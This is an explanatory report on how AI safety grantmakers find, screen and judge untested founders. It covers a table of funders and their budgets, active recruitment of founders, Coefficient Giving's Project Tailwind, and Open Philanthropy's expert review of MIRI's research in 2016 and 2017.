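# How AI safety funders evaluate people who want to found an organization

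## Who funds new AI safety organizations, and what they have to judge

AI safety is research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm through misuse or loss of human control. Outside AI companies and governments, nonprofits do much of this work, and most of them depend on grants. A few philanthropic funders supply most of the money, so their decisions largely determine which new organizations get started.

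A grantmaker investigates requests for money and recommends or decides on grants, nearly always with somebody else's money. Many applicants are untested founders, people who want to start an organization and have never led one.

A founding grant is the first money that lets a founder begin. It mostly pays salaries for the founders and perhaps one or two others, and it also covers what the first project needs, such as computing or the cost of running a course. The sums can be small. When EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, announced a new AI fund in August 2026, it wrote that getting a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs.

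Applicants differ widely in experience. Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant that Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, made in 2019 to a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The students wanted a summer program to prepare software engineers for AI safety careers, and their project became MATS, now one of the field's main training programs. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes the same funder giving seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and had other offers. Applicants do not need to have a legal entity yet. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* invites nonprofits, companies and individuals, and the platform provides fiscal sponsorship for individuals whose work counts as charitable, in which an existing charity receives the money on the person's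 behalf. Its form has four required parts, covering what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistics.

A founding grant gives an organization a runway, which is how long it can keep working before its money runs out. A team that holds $150,000 and spends $25,000 a month has six months. Since a funder may take up to three months to decide, the founders have to ask for more money about halfway through.

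### The funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) keeps a running count of the field's funders, including Manifund itself. The figures below are those it listed on November 1, 2026. They cover all of each funder's AI safety giving, to existing organizations as well as new ones.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure | Takes unsolicited applications? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
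| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) | $409M | $1B | Its plan for all catastrophic risks | Through open calls, and a general form for field-building |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate from partial announcements | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, now offline | Only in occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Stated upper limit | By email, but it answers few |
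| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100M | Its stated plan | Only in occasional calls |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Main grant round, already decided | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for its first round | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | $15M (estimate) | $40M | Private communication to Manifund | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate | Only in occasional calls |
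| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Projection from ten months of grants | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | $10M | Estimate from a pledge over several years | Yes |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Projection from ten months of grants | Yes |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Money LTFF held when it closed | Yes, the new fund |

Only the 2025 column approximates money paid, and even there Coefficient Giving's $409 million is a sum of its public grants lists, which omit some grants. SFF's 2026 figure is the most reliable of the forecasts, though SFF has revised it down slightly since September and it leaves out three smaller rounds. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least reliable. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* promises at least $1 billion over a year across all its programs, and by November 1 the foundation had published no list of the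 AI safety grants within that total. Lightcone Commons has announced its first-round results since Manifund's count.

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, counting some money twice where one funder pays through another. Coefficient Giving made up more than 70 percent of the 2025 total. Several of these funders share donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's budget. Moskovitz also gave $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who started funding SFF in 2019, gave $34 million. Both men also fund Lightcone Commons. An applicant to all three may be asking for the same two donors' money, although different evaluators will read the application.

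For years, LTFF was the well-known place where people with small projects and no introductions could apply for funding at any time. It gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, then shrank sharply, and its managers closed it in August 2026. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* attributes this partly to the managers' other projects and partly to legal trouble for the fund's parent charity over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. About $3.7 million remained. Roughly $2.8 million was set to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million went to seed the Transformative AI Fund, whose grants are typically under $150,000. The managers chose not to pass on the LTFF name because their lead thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and a new team should earn its own.

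Far more money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so. But funding could also fall with AI company values. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz already have a great deal of money tied to those values. If so, a crash would shorten the runway of most of the field at once.

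The last column of the table reflects two kinds of grantmaking. Passive funders judge the applications and renewals they receive, while active funders decide what organization is missing and recruit someone to found it. Most large funders lean towards active grantmaking. Jake Mendel, who makes technical grants at Coefficient Giving, writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that he spends most of his time getting better proposals, by describing the projects he wants or pitching research plans to promising people. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened in September 2026, applies the same approach on a larger scale. EA Funds leans towards passive grantmaking for its new fund. It expects a meaningful share of its best grants to be for things it would not have known to ask for, which is an argument for letting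 anyone apply.

### Why a founder is hard to judge

Like AI safety funders, start-up investors bet on unproven people and expect most of those bets to fail. *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, a small funder that grew out of LTFF, likens the fund's approach to that of a venture capital firm that backs many companies for the sake of the few that succeed. But unlike a safety funder, a start-up investor can see within a couple of years whether customers will pay and how later investors value the company, and both groups have their own money at stake. The investor also owns a share of the company, so a good choice pays for the next one.

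A grantmaker gets neither. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, but by default it donates the equity (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Lightcone Commons points out that investors compete to go first, because early money buys the most equity, whereas donors would rather go last, because another donor's grant frees their own money for something else. This hurts untested founders, because each funder has a reason to wait for another to take the first risk.

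Grantmakers have no revenue to look at, so they need other signs of quality. According to Lightcone Commons, very few reliable ones exist, and applicants can game most of those. Calculation also helps less than in other charitable fields. Coefficient Giving requires its global health grants to have a social return of at least 2,000 times the money spent, but it does not apply that number to AI safety. AI safety grantmakers mostly use rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar past grants, according to 80,000 Hours.

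Those past results arrive slowly. MATS began with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. None of that was visible in 2019. Berger fairly cites MATS as a grantee that did not look important at the start, but a success picked by a funder doesn't show how many equally modest projects came to nothing. EA Funds expects most early grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional large success making up for the rest. If that is right, a single failure or success is weak evidence about a grantmaker's judgement. Distinguishing good judgement from luck would take dozens of outcomes, spread over years.

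Experts also disagree about what helps, and sometimes about whether a kind of work does good or harm. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, quotes a 2020 post in which Luke Muehlhauser, who led the funder's AI governance work, asked whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would lower catastrophic risk or raise it by favoring development in countries with laxer standards. The funder responded by supporting people on several sides, including two groups whose papers pointed in opposite directions on whether language models help people carry out biological attacks. This makes sense for a large funder that can't settle the question, but it does little to help a grantmaker judge a single applicant. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regret grants that did damage, such as those for advocacy that provoked a political backlash or weak research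 that discredited a promising approach.

Very few people investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell, who left Coefficient Giving in early 2026 after two and a half years there, put the number at 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide, and says the estimate took twenty minutes. Manifund's staff figures for the funders in the table add up to about 140, but they include support staff. Dividing the table's totals by Hazell's range gives roughly $10–20 million per grantmaker in 2025, and $30–60 million in 2026 if the number of grantmakers had not grown. Muehlhauser similarly says a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year.

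Hazell regularly saw funders reject or delay proposals that looked good enough because nobody had time to examine them. A single call can bring in 500 projects. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for the information that would let him say no fastest, to save his time for the strongest proposals. This is a sensible way to manage a queue, but it disadvantages people whose strengths take time to show, as an untested founder's often do.

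Not everyone thinks more grantmakers would fix this. Peter Favaloro, writing when the funder was still Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had held back its technical grants, but added that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. The outgoing head of LTFF doubts that evaluators' hours are the main limit. In their view, the field lacks the ability to notice important ideas that others underrate, and full-time grantmaking is poor training for this because grantmakers spend little time building organizations or doing technical work. LTFF therefore relied on part-time evaluators who did such work. These positions are partly compatible, because if good founders are scarce, more grantmakers could still help a lot by finding and persuading founders, even though sorting applications would achieve little.

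### Two questions

The grantmaker is trying to answer two questions, which 80,000 Hours separates: how much good the project would do if carried out well, and how well these particular people would carry it out. The answers combine more like a product than a sum, so funding does little good if the project is unimportant or the team can't deliver it.

A grantmaker judges the project by its agenda, meaning the research or policy work the organization plans to do, and its theory of change, meaning how that work would achieve its aim. For example, if a group proposes to test AI models for dangerous abilities, its theory of change might be that companies will delay a release when the tests find them. A grantmaker can question each step by asking which company would give the group access, who there would read the results, and why they would act on them. Knowledge of the subject helps a great deal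 in questioning these steps.

It helps less with judging people, as 80,000 Hours notes. The main evidence about people is a track record that others can check, such as papers, software, a course they ran, or a team they hired. How much any of it counts depends on the project. A strong researcher may be the wrong person to found a policy group, and 80,000 Hours has often heard grantmakers say, "I don't think this person would come across well on Capitol Hill."

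How a proposal arises affects whether the funder's judgement of the plan or of the founder matters more. In passive grantmaking, the applicant brings both the plan and the team, and the grantmaker assesses them together. In active grantmaking, the funder is usually convinced of the project before meeting the founder, so nearly all the remaining doubt is about the person. That doubt is harder to reduce. A grantmaker can improve a weak plan in a few conversations by questioning the theory of change, moving money between parts of the budget or suggesting a hire. Changing what a founder is capable of takes longer, but grantmakers do help with people too. One found a performance coach for a first-time chief executive, and another flew abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organization.

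An untested founder may have a long track record with an important gap. Ten good papers are evidence of research ability, but much weaker evidence that their author can hire four people, keep them working on the same thing, and notice in time that the money is running out.

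## Finding candidates and choosing whom to investigate

Founders and funders find each other in four main ways. A founder can submit a general application or answer a request for proposals, someone else can recommend the founder, or the funder can seek out and recruit a founder.

General applications suit people who have their own idea but no contacts. They matter least at Coefficient Giving, the funder with the most money, which, according to Manifund, usually finds its grants through its own research. Someone with an unusual idea and no contacts is probably more likely to get a careful reading at a smaller funder.

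In a request for proposals, the funder describes the work it wants, and applicants propose a plan and a team. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call that closed in October 2026, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI development safe. Astralis expected the first application to take under an hour, and planned to reply within four weeks and decide within eight.

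Such calls also prompt new proposals. Coefficient Giving learned this in its early years, when it was part of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its staff had been exploring a field first and deciding about money only after they found a project. They found noticeably more to fund when they announced an interest in funding a field before they knew of any project in it.

The drawback of open calls is that they can bring in more proposals than staff can evaluate. Open Philanthropy once invited anyone to propose AI governance projects and hoped to keep the call open indefinitely, but warned that it might have to pause if staff couldn't keep up. The deadline in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* was January 25, 2026. Hazell says the funder paused the call partly to free staff for active grantmaking.

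Referrals reach people who never applied. Evaluators at Lightcone Commons can recommend any organization, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, and the platform also takes in applications from Manifund, LTFF and Grantmaking.ai. Outside programs also bring founders together. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes the launch of a two-week program in San Francisco for people who want to found AI safety organizations. Two days of advertising brought five sign-ups, three of them spam. Five days later the program had 30 participants and was turning people away. The organizer rates the participants very highly, but the team was also designing the program in those five days and probably couldn't examine 30 people closely, so a funder should treat admission as weak evidence.

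### Active grantmaking, step by step

Recruitment takes the most work of the four. According to Muehlhauser, Coefficient Giving scopes an organization that would fill an important gap, headhunts a suitable founder, and convinces that person to take the money and build it, with the project reshaped around the founder's strengths and view of the problem.

Scoping starts from a view of what the field lacks. Hazell writes that a grantmaker has to form opinions on, among other things, which threats matter most, who is already working on them, what holds the best groups back, and what nobody is doing. He found that even at a funder that had made grants for ten years, a week or so spent on a neglected area could turn up exciting opportunities. Muehlhauser's examples of gaps include a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialized outside auditors, and technology for verifying international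 AI agreements. Coefficient Giving's technical team gives some of this work to fellows from MATS, the program it helped start in 2019. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows may interview outside experts, write up how important, neglected and tractable a possible project is, and pitch it to potential grantees.

According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers look for candidates at conferences and read new work to find people with interesting ideas, then ask them what they would do with a million dollars. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving was also hiring recruiters to headhunt founders. Many of the people it wants already have good jobs. The head of its AI and biosecurity work argues in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that many people, especially staff at frontier AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects.

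Persuading someone to found an organization depends partly on pay and speed. Coefficient Giving tells founders to budget for competitive salaries, and it can move fast for someone it wants. It approved $10 million for the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation, so that he could start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Few untested founders have a reputation that can replace so much of an investigation, and a Fields Medal is evidence of mathematical ability that leaves most questions about running an institute open.

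The last step, reshaping, matters because a good candidate rarely matches a description written before anyone met them. If a funder wants an auditing group but the best person available is an engineer who thinks auditors lack decent tools, it may make more sense to start an organization that builds those tools.

Muehlhauser says all this takes much more staff time per dollar than judging renewals and incoming applications, though he doesn't say how many hours. Hazell says the work is often poorly defined, so a grantmaker who isn't a self-starter can easily get nowhere. He also says his team left many promising ideas unexplored because it lacked the staff. A grantmaker who has designed an organization and spent weeks persuading someone to lead it also has to judge whether that person should get the money. It is hard to say no by then, which is a good reason to have a colleague who took no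 part in the recruiting evaluate the candidate.

SFF gives away tens of millions of dollars by having part-time evaluators judge applications. Coefficient Giving chose a more laborious kind of grantmaking despite being short of staff. Muehlhauser's reason is that good applications never arrived for most of the work his team wanted done, and that this mattered more as he came to expect powerful AI sooner. His colleagues add that organizations need time to hire and plan, so groups have to start now to be able to use the money if large new donors appear in two years. Coefficient Giving is also trying to spend far more than before. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, about as much as in all of 2025.

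### Nonprofits that funders started

In *Funder-Initiated Startups* (2015), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky reported that funders had taken a leading role in creating many nonprofits that later became major. This surprised him, because the people best suited to start an organization would seem to be those who can work on it full time, and most successful companies come from entrepreneurs rather than investors.

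Open Philanthropy suggested some reasons for the difference. Funders' interests can determine which nonprofits people try to start. Also, someone who sees a good business idea carried out badly might start a rival company, but someone who sees a well-funded nonprofit doing a poor job may be more likely to join it and try to improve it. That would help organizations created by funders, which may struggle at first to find the right leader.

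Karnofsky's examples are all nonprofits that became large, so they show that funders can start good organizations but not how many such attempts failed. Open Philanthropy called creating an organization viable but "something of a last resort", because it takes much more work than supporting an existing one. Coefficient Giving now considers creating organizations part of the job. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because when nobody is working on a problem, a funder has no existing organization to support.

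The main worry about recruited founders is that the idea belongs to somebody else. *Notable Lessons from the Open Philanthropy Project*, published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, says a project can be expected to go better when the person running it fully believes in the plan than when they are carrying out a funder's wishes. This is plausible, but there seems to be no published comparison of recruited AI safety founders with those who brought their own idea.

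Founders recruited by a funder may be less committed. According to 80,000 Hours, applicants may go to great lengths to follow a suggestion that the grantmaker doesn't feel strongly about, so a recruited founder's early enthusiasm may be politeness towards someone with money. The incentives also differ from those in business. A commenter on the original post on GiveWell's blog (2015) pointed out that rich people do start companies and pay a team to do most of the work, and gave Peter Thiel's role at Palantir as a likely example. But such a team usually owns shares in the company, while a nonprofit founder has no such stake to keep them there when the work goes badly.

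On the other hand, a recruited founder often gives up a good salary or another offer, which is better evidence of commitment than anything written on a form. People who arrive with their own idea may be committed to a bad one. The safest choice is probably someone who already partly wanted to do the project. When Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship, the group had already considered one, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

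A grantmaker can test whether a candidate will make the project their own by describing the gap the funder wants to fill and holding back the proposed solution. A candidate who comes back with a different plan, or argues that the funder has picked the wrong gap, has started to do so. The grantmaker can also ask what the candidate would do if this funder said no. Someone who would look for money elsewhere probably wants the organization to exist.

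### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving's call for founders, Project Tailwind, combines recruitment with a public form. *About Project Tailwind* asks for "philanthropic founders", meaning entrepreneurs who will pursue social good that markets won't provide. The call begins with a list of initiatives that Coefficient Giving wants. Each one has the endorsement of a grantmaker who has thought about the problem and wants to fund a solution, according to Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*. Applicants can also propose other initiatives, and existing teams can apply.

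Coefficient Giving expects many of its most promising leads to come from sources other than its application form, according to *We want the world's top talent at the helm*. Alongside the call for applications, it is starting a talent scout program, paying a bounty for successful founder referrals, contacting more people directly, and holding pitch days and workshops with other organizations. Applicants who can get an introduction or a place at a pitch day would do well to take it and fill in the form as well.

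Applicants first express interest through the form. Coefficient Giving then invites promising candidates to send a proposal covering their track record, relevant capabilities and vision for the initiative. Especially strong candidates may skip the proposal and go straight to a short pitch meeting with the team, which aims to decide soon afterwards. The team looks for qualities ranging from technical strength to a record of spotting talent, and the grants run from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* also advises people to talk to anyone already working on the problem before starting something new, since they may do better by proposing a new team inside an existing organization.

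Coefficient Giving uses software to filter out submissions that don't bear directly on catastrophic risks from AI or that its systems flag as AI-written. It doesn't expect to answer everyone, and says it may stop accepting submissions if too many arrive. These terms are harder on applicants than those Astralis offered. Applicants who hear nothing can't tell whether a grantmaker turned the idea down, a filter removed it by mistake, or nobody has read it yet. It is safer to name the catastrophic risk in the opening lines and, because detectors of AI-written text make mistakes, to write the submission without a model's help.

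By early December 2026, Coefficient Giving had published no results from Tailwind, and no detailed outside criticism of it seems to have appeared. Outsiders can't yet tell how many people applied, how many got a meeting, or whether the founders found by scouts were better than those who came through the form. That comparison would be the most useful result for other funders.

### The first screen

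However grantmakers find candidates, they find more than they can investigate. An investigation involves many questions, and a bad enough answer to any of them is a reason to stop. It makes sense to look for a quick no by starting with the question most likely to produce such an answer per minute spent.

Suppose that reading a summary takes five minutes and rules out 60 percent of applicants, while an hour's call rules out half of the people the grantmaker talks to. Reading first takes an average of 29 minutes per applicant, because everyone takes five minutes and the remaining 40 percent take another hour. Calling first takes an average of 62.5 minutes. For 500 proposals, reading first takes about 240 hours and calling first about 520. Both orders reject the same people, as long as the two checks are independent.

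The quickest checks are whether the project bears on the risk the funder cares about, whether a capable group is already doing it, and whether the founder has the time. A grantmaker can often answer these questions from a page of text. Finding out whether other funders have already turned the project down takes a little longer. 80,000 Hours warns grantmakers about adverse selection, meaning that the proposals still looking for money include some that others rejected for good reasons. The grantmaker has to find out what those reasons were and decide whether they agree with them. A fast answer helps the applicant, who may have a job offer waiting.

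Looking for a quick reason to reject works badly for untested founders if the grantmaker does it without thinking, because the quickest reason, that they have never run anything, applies to all of them. A screener in a hurry could have rejected the students behind MATS, whose program was still a side project. If a few large successes justify all the other grants, missing one also matters far more than saving the hour a call would have taken. One remedy is to look as well for one exceptional thing, such as a result that experts admire or a course that strangers paid to attend, and to take the call whenever there is one.

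A screen that relies on written applications also favors people who write well about themselves. Lightcone Commons notes that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively. A modest researcher who sends four dry sentences may look worse than a weaker one with a practised pitch. Scouts and referrals can correct for this, because somebody who knows the researcher can explain what the application left out. But they don't help people whom no scout or referrer knows, such as someone working alone in a country with no AI safety community.

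Funders rarely find out about these losses, because they lose track of most people they screen out. The shortage of excellent technical projects that Favaloro reported came from a search for grants Open Philanthropy was missing, so it is some evidence that few established researchers were being missed. It is much weaker evidence about new founders, because the search was for projects that were ready to start, and an untested founder's project seldom is. Shared application pools like the one at Lightcone Commons let someone with different tastes consider people whom another funder rejected. A funder could also investigate a few randomly chosen applicants it screened out each round to estimate roughly how many good ones it is losing.

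## Judging research ability from what a candidate has produced

When someone who wants to start a research organization passes the first screen, their past research is usually the most detailed evidence a grantmaker has. Papers have often had some outside review, code lets other people check whether a method works, and public write-ups help show how the candidate reasons. A project done under a mentor is harder to interpret because the mentor may have supplied the idea. Outsiders may not be able to see work done inside an AI company.

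### What funders ask for

Funders differ in how much of a track record they expect. The table compares four sets of published criteria. The technical criteria come from Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) criteria come from *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), which two of the fund's managers wrote.

| Funder | Research record | People new to the field |
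|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety call, 2025 | Criteria vary across 21 research areas | Welcome, even if they have barely thought about the topic |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance call, closed January 2026 | The project leader should have produced high-quality research | Possible if the project is promising and has a clear scope, and named advisors help |
| Long-Term Future Fund, closed August 2026 | Relevant past work, dedication, signs of exceptional talent | Stipends for retraining and early independent research |
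| ARM Fund | Valuable past work, preferably in a related area | Very open, if something else suggests they may do great work |

The criteria for governance research are the strictest. Coefficient Giving prefers research projects that run at, or closely with, an established institution such as a think tank, which makes it harder for someone who plans to leave one. This is probably because policy research is harder to check. Other researchers can rerun an experiment on a language model, but it may take years to learn whether a policy paper gave good advice, so the author's history and institution count for more.

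Open Philanthropy welcomed newcomers to its technical call for proposals because it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do impactful work. It set a higher bar for new research organizations and promised to do more due diligence on them. Coefficient Giving's governance team generally discourages proposals for new organizations with broad aims. A newcomer who wants to found something may therefore do better to get funding for one project first and use the results to argue for an organization.

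LTFF's managers gave the most detail about borderline cases. A typical applicant was a student or recent graduate of a top university with some interest in the field, above-average but not exceptional competence, and a proposal the managers didn't find compelling. Sometimes a prominent researcher was mentoring the applicant and was excited about the project, but this didn't settle the decision. The median such applicant would have just cleared the fund's bar before November 2022 and fallen slightly short of it over the following months, after the fund raised the bar. A rejection can therefore depend as much on a fund's budget as on the applicant's ability.

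The managers also invented representative grants to show donors what more money would buy. Even with very little money, they would probably have paid $55,000 for a highly recommended graduate with a doctorate in theoretical computer science to spend a year looking for new ways that AI models fail. They ranked a $2,000 travel grant for a doctoral student to present an alignment paper much lower because they didn't think the research was especially impactful, and the conference's prestige evidently did little to change their minds.

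Funders also consider work other than papers. Coefficient Giving's call for projects to improve high-stakes decision-making lists a history of developing or marketing widely used apps alongside publications and academic training. Funders can also help people build a record. In a public question session held by the Long-Term Future Fund in 2020, fund manager Adam Gleave explained that employers avoid promising but risky hires because firing people is costly. Paying such people to work independently for a while gives them a portfolio to show. Another manager, Asya Bergal, agreed that entry-level safety jobs were so competitive that failing to get one was weak evidence against a person.

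Asked *What generally is your criteria for evaluating opportunities?*, an LTFF manager said they didn't expect to score applications on any simple rubric. Competence and track record mattered, but the manager relied mostly on their own judgment of what is important and whether the plan would work. That judgment is limited by how well the manager understands the subject.

### Finding someone who can judge the work

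Some grantmakers can judge research themselves. According to MATS, Mendel, who is on Coefficient Giving's technical team, used to be a research scientist at the safety organization Apollo Research, and his colleague Max Nadeau studied the robustness and interpretability of machine learning models. But a small team can't know every subject well, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the research areas in its 2025 call leaned towards those its evaluators knew. A founder with an unusual agenda is likely to be working outside those areas.

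Open Philanthropy faced this problem in 2016, when it assessed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical and computer science research on AI risk. MIRI had existed since 2000, so its leaders were not untested founders, but it had only done technical research full time since 2013. Most of its researchers were fairly recent hires, and very few people outside MIRI were clearly qualified to judge the work.

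MIRI's main agenda, called Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical. Much of it concerned logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. For example, the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is a fixed number, but someone who can't compute it should give each digit from 0 to 9 about a one in ten chance. MIRI thought people would need a theory of this kind of reasoning to make very capable AI systems reliable.

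Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It asked MIRI to favor results by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether the next researcher MIRI hired would do valuable work. Eight outside academics, seven of them professors, assessed how sound, new and difficult the results were. Four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) assessed how much the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether that agenda would reduce the risk from AI. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the advisors and Open Philanthropy staff met for a day to compare their impressions.

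Outside reviewers saw only four of the five results. The fifth, on logical induction, was unpublished and MIRI wanted to keep it confidential at the time, so Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation on it and wrote reviews. A funder could evaluate the unpublished work of a candidate leaving an AI company in the same way, if the company lets one or two trusted people hear about it.

### How the reviewers disagreed

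Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes two outside reviews of the same paper, on making predictions when feedback arrives after ever longer delays. The reviewers differed widely on how hard the work was. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought a postdoc or junior professor would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two more to write a correct argument. This reviewer also found errors in the proofs that would take considerable effort to fix. They also disagreed about novelty. One knew of no other work on unlimited delays, while the other cited a 2013 paper that already allowed them.

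The exception was a paper on software that can reason about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer thought the work was excellent and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Two of the advisors who reviewed it doubted that the problem would matter for real AI systems, though they admitted they weren't well qualified to judge the paper's technical merit. A grantmaker would have had to ask both the outside reviewer and the advisors to hear that the work was excellent but might not matter.

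The reviewers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisors' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. Christiano, who had thought about the subject the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy took this as a sign that he might understand something the others had missed.

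Before sending out the papers, the lead investigator, Nick Beckstead, asked MIRI to predict the reviews. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, expected lukewarm reactions. He published the predictions with his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). For one paper on logical uncertainty, he gave a 60 percent chance that an outside reviewer would find it "meh", and 20 percent each to good and bad. He was wrong about the proofs, in which he had not expected serious flaws, and too pessimistic about the paper that impressed its reviewer.

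Soares agreed that neither of the two reviewed papers on logical uncertainty was very compelling on its own. One gave a method that respected the logical relationships between statements, and the other gave a method that learned from patterns, but simple versions of the two conflicted. MIRI cared about that conflict, and its attempts to resolve it led to logical induction. One of the technical advisors had noticed the conflict and thought it might lead to something more exciting, but the outside academics had little chance to notice it because they were assessing single papers. Grantmakers can avoid missing such connections by asking candidates which of their results belong together and sending those to the same reviewer.

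Asking candidates to predict their reviews also helps a grantmaker decide how much a bad review should count. Suppose 80 percent of reviewers would be unimpressed by weak work in an obscure field, and 60 percent would be unimpressed even by strong work because they don't see why the questions matter. A grantmaker who starts out thinking the work is equally likely to be weak or strong should put the chance that it is strong at about 43 percent after one unimpressed review, or about 67 percent after one enthusiastic review. But a candidate who expects bad reviews has a reason to predict them and blame the reviewers in advance.

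### The two grants

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Because of its doubts about the research, it recommended $500,000 for one year. It still supported a grant because it was unsure of its own assessment and thought MIRI could bring more people and ideas into a very small field. It also credited MIRI with drawing attention early on to the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, and with helping other researchers and organizations get started. The five results would not have shown these contributions. Part of the money compensated MIRI for its senior staff's time, since the review had taken several times as much effort as charities usually put into one. According to MIRI (2016), this was still its largest grant to date.

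A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $1.25 million a year for three years, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's budget. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of logical induction, the result that no outside academic had reviewed in 2016. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

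On balance, the opinions of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors still left it skeptical of research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Open Philanthropy wrote that it wouldn't normally make a grant like MIRI's to a lab because of one review, but that this review strengthened the case that MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It continued its support in 2019 with $2,652,500 over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019).

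Giving one review that much weight makes sense when few people understand the work and the funder is betting on a small chance of a large success. But a funder that asks enough people will eventually find one who admires the work, even if it is weak. If ten qualified people each had an independent 10 percent chance of admiring weak work, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one of them did. So it matters how many people a grantmaker asked before finding one who admired the work, and Open Philanthropy didn't give that number when it explained the 2017 grant.

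Few founding grants justify a process this elaborate. For small grants in its 2025 technical call, Open Philanthropy expected to need only written plans and a short video call. A grantmaker considering a $100,000 request could still copy the most useful parts by getting the candidate's predictions, then sending the candidate's best work to two experts and asking them separately how hard it was and whether it matters.

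### Whether a good researcher will make a good founder

Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI's management separately from its papers. Beckstead spoke to the staff about management practices, hiring and budget. An untested founder has no staff to ask, so it is tempting to rely on excellent research alone.

A body of research is good evidence of some abilities a founder needs. If someone has chosen several questions that turned out to matter, they can probably choose an organization's first project. Finished work is evidence of persistence, and a grantmaker can check how much there is. For example, of the five results MIRI submitted, three were complete papers, one was a draft and one hadn't been written up. Errors in proofs, or ignorance of earlier work, count against a candidate's technical judgement.

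Papers are weak evidence of management ability and almost no evidence of whether their author can stop a failing project. Researchers seldom publish the projects they abandon, so a grantmaker has to ask about them. Useful questions include what the candidate last gave up, when they first had doubts, and how long they kept going after that.

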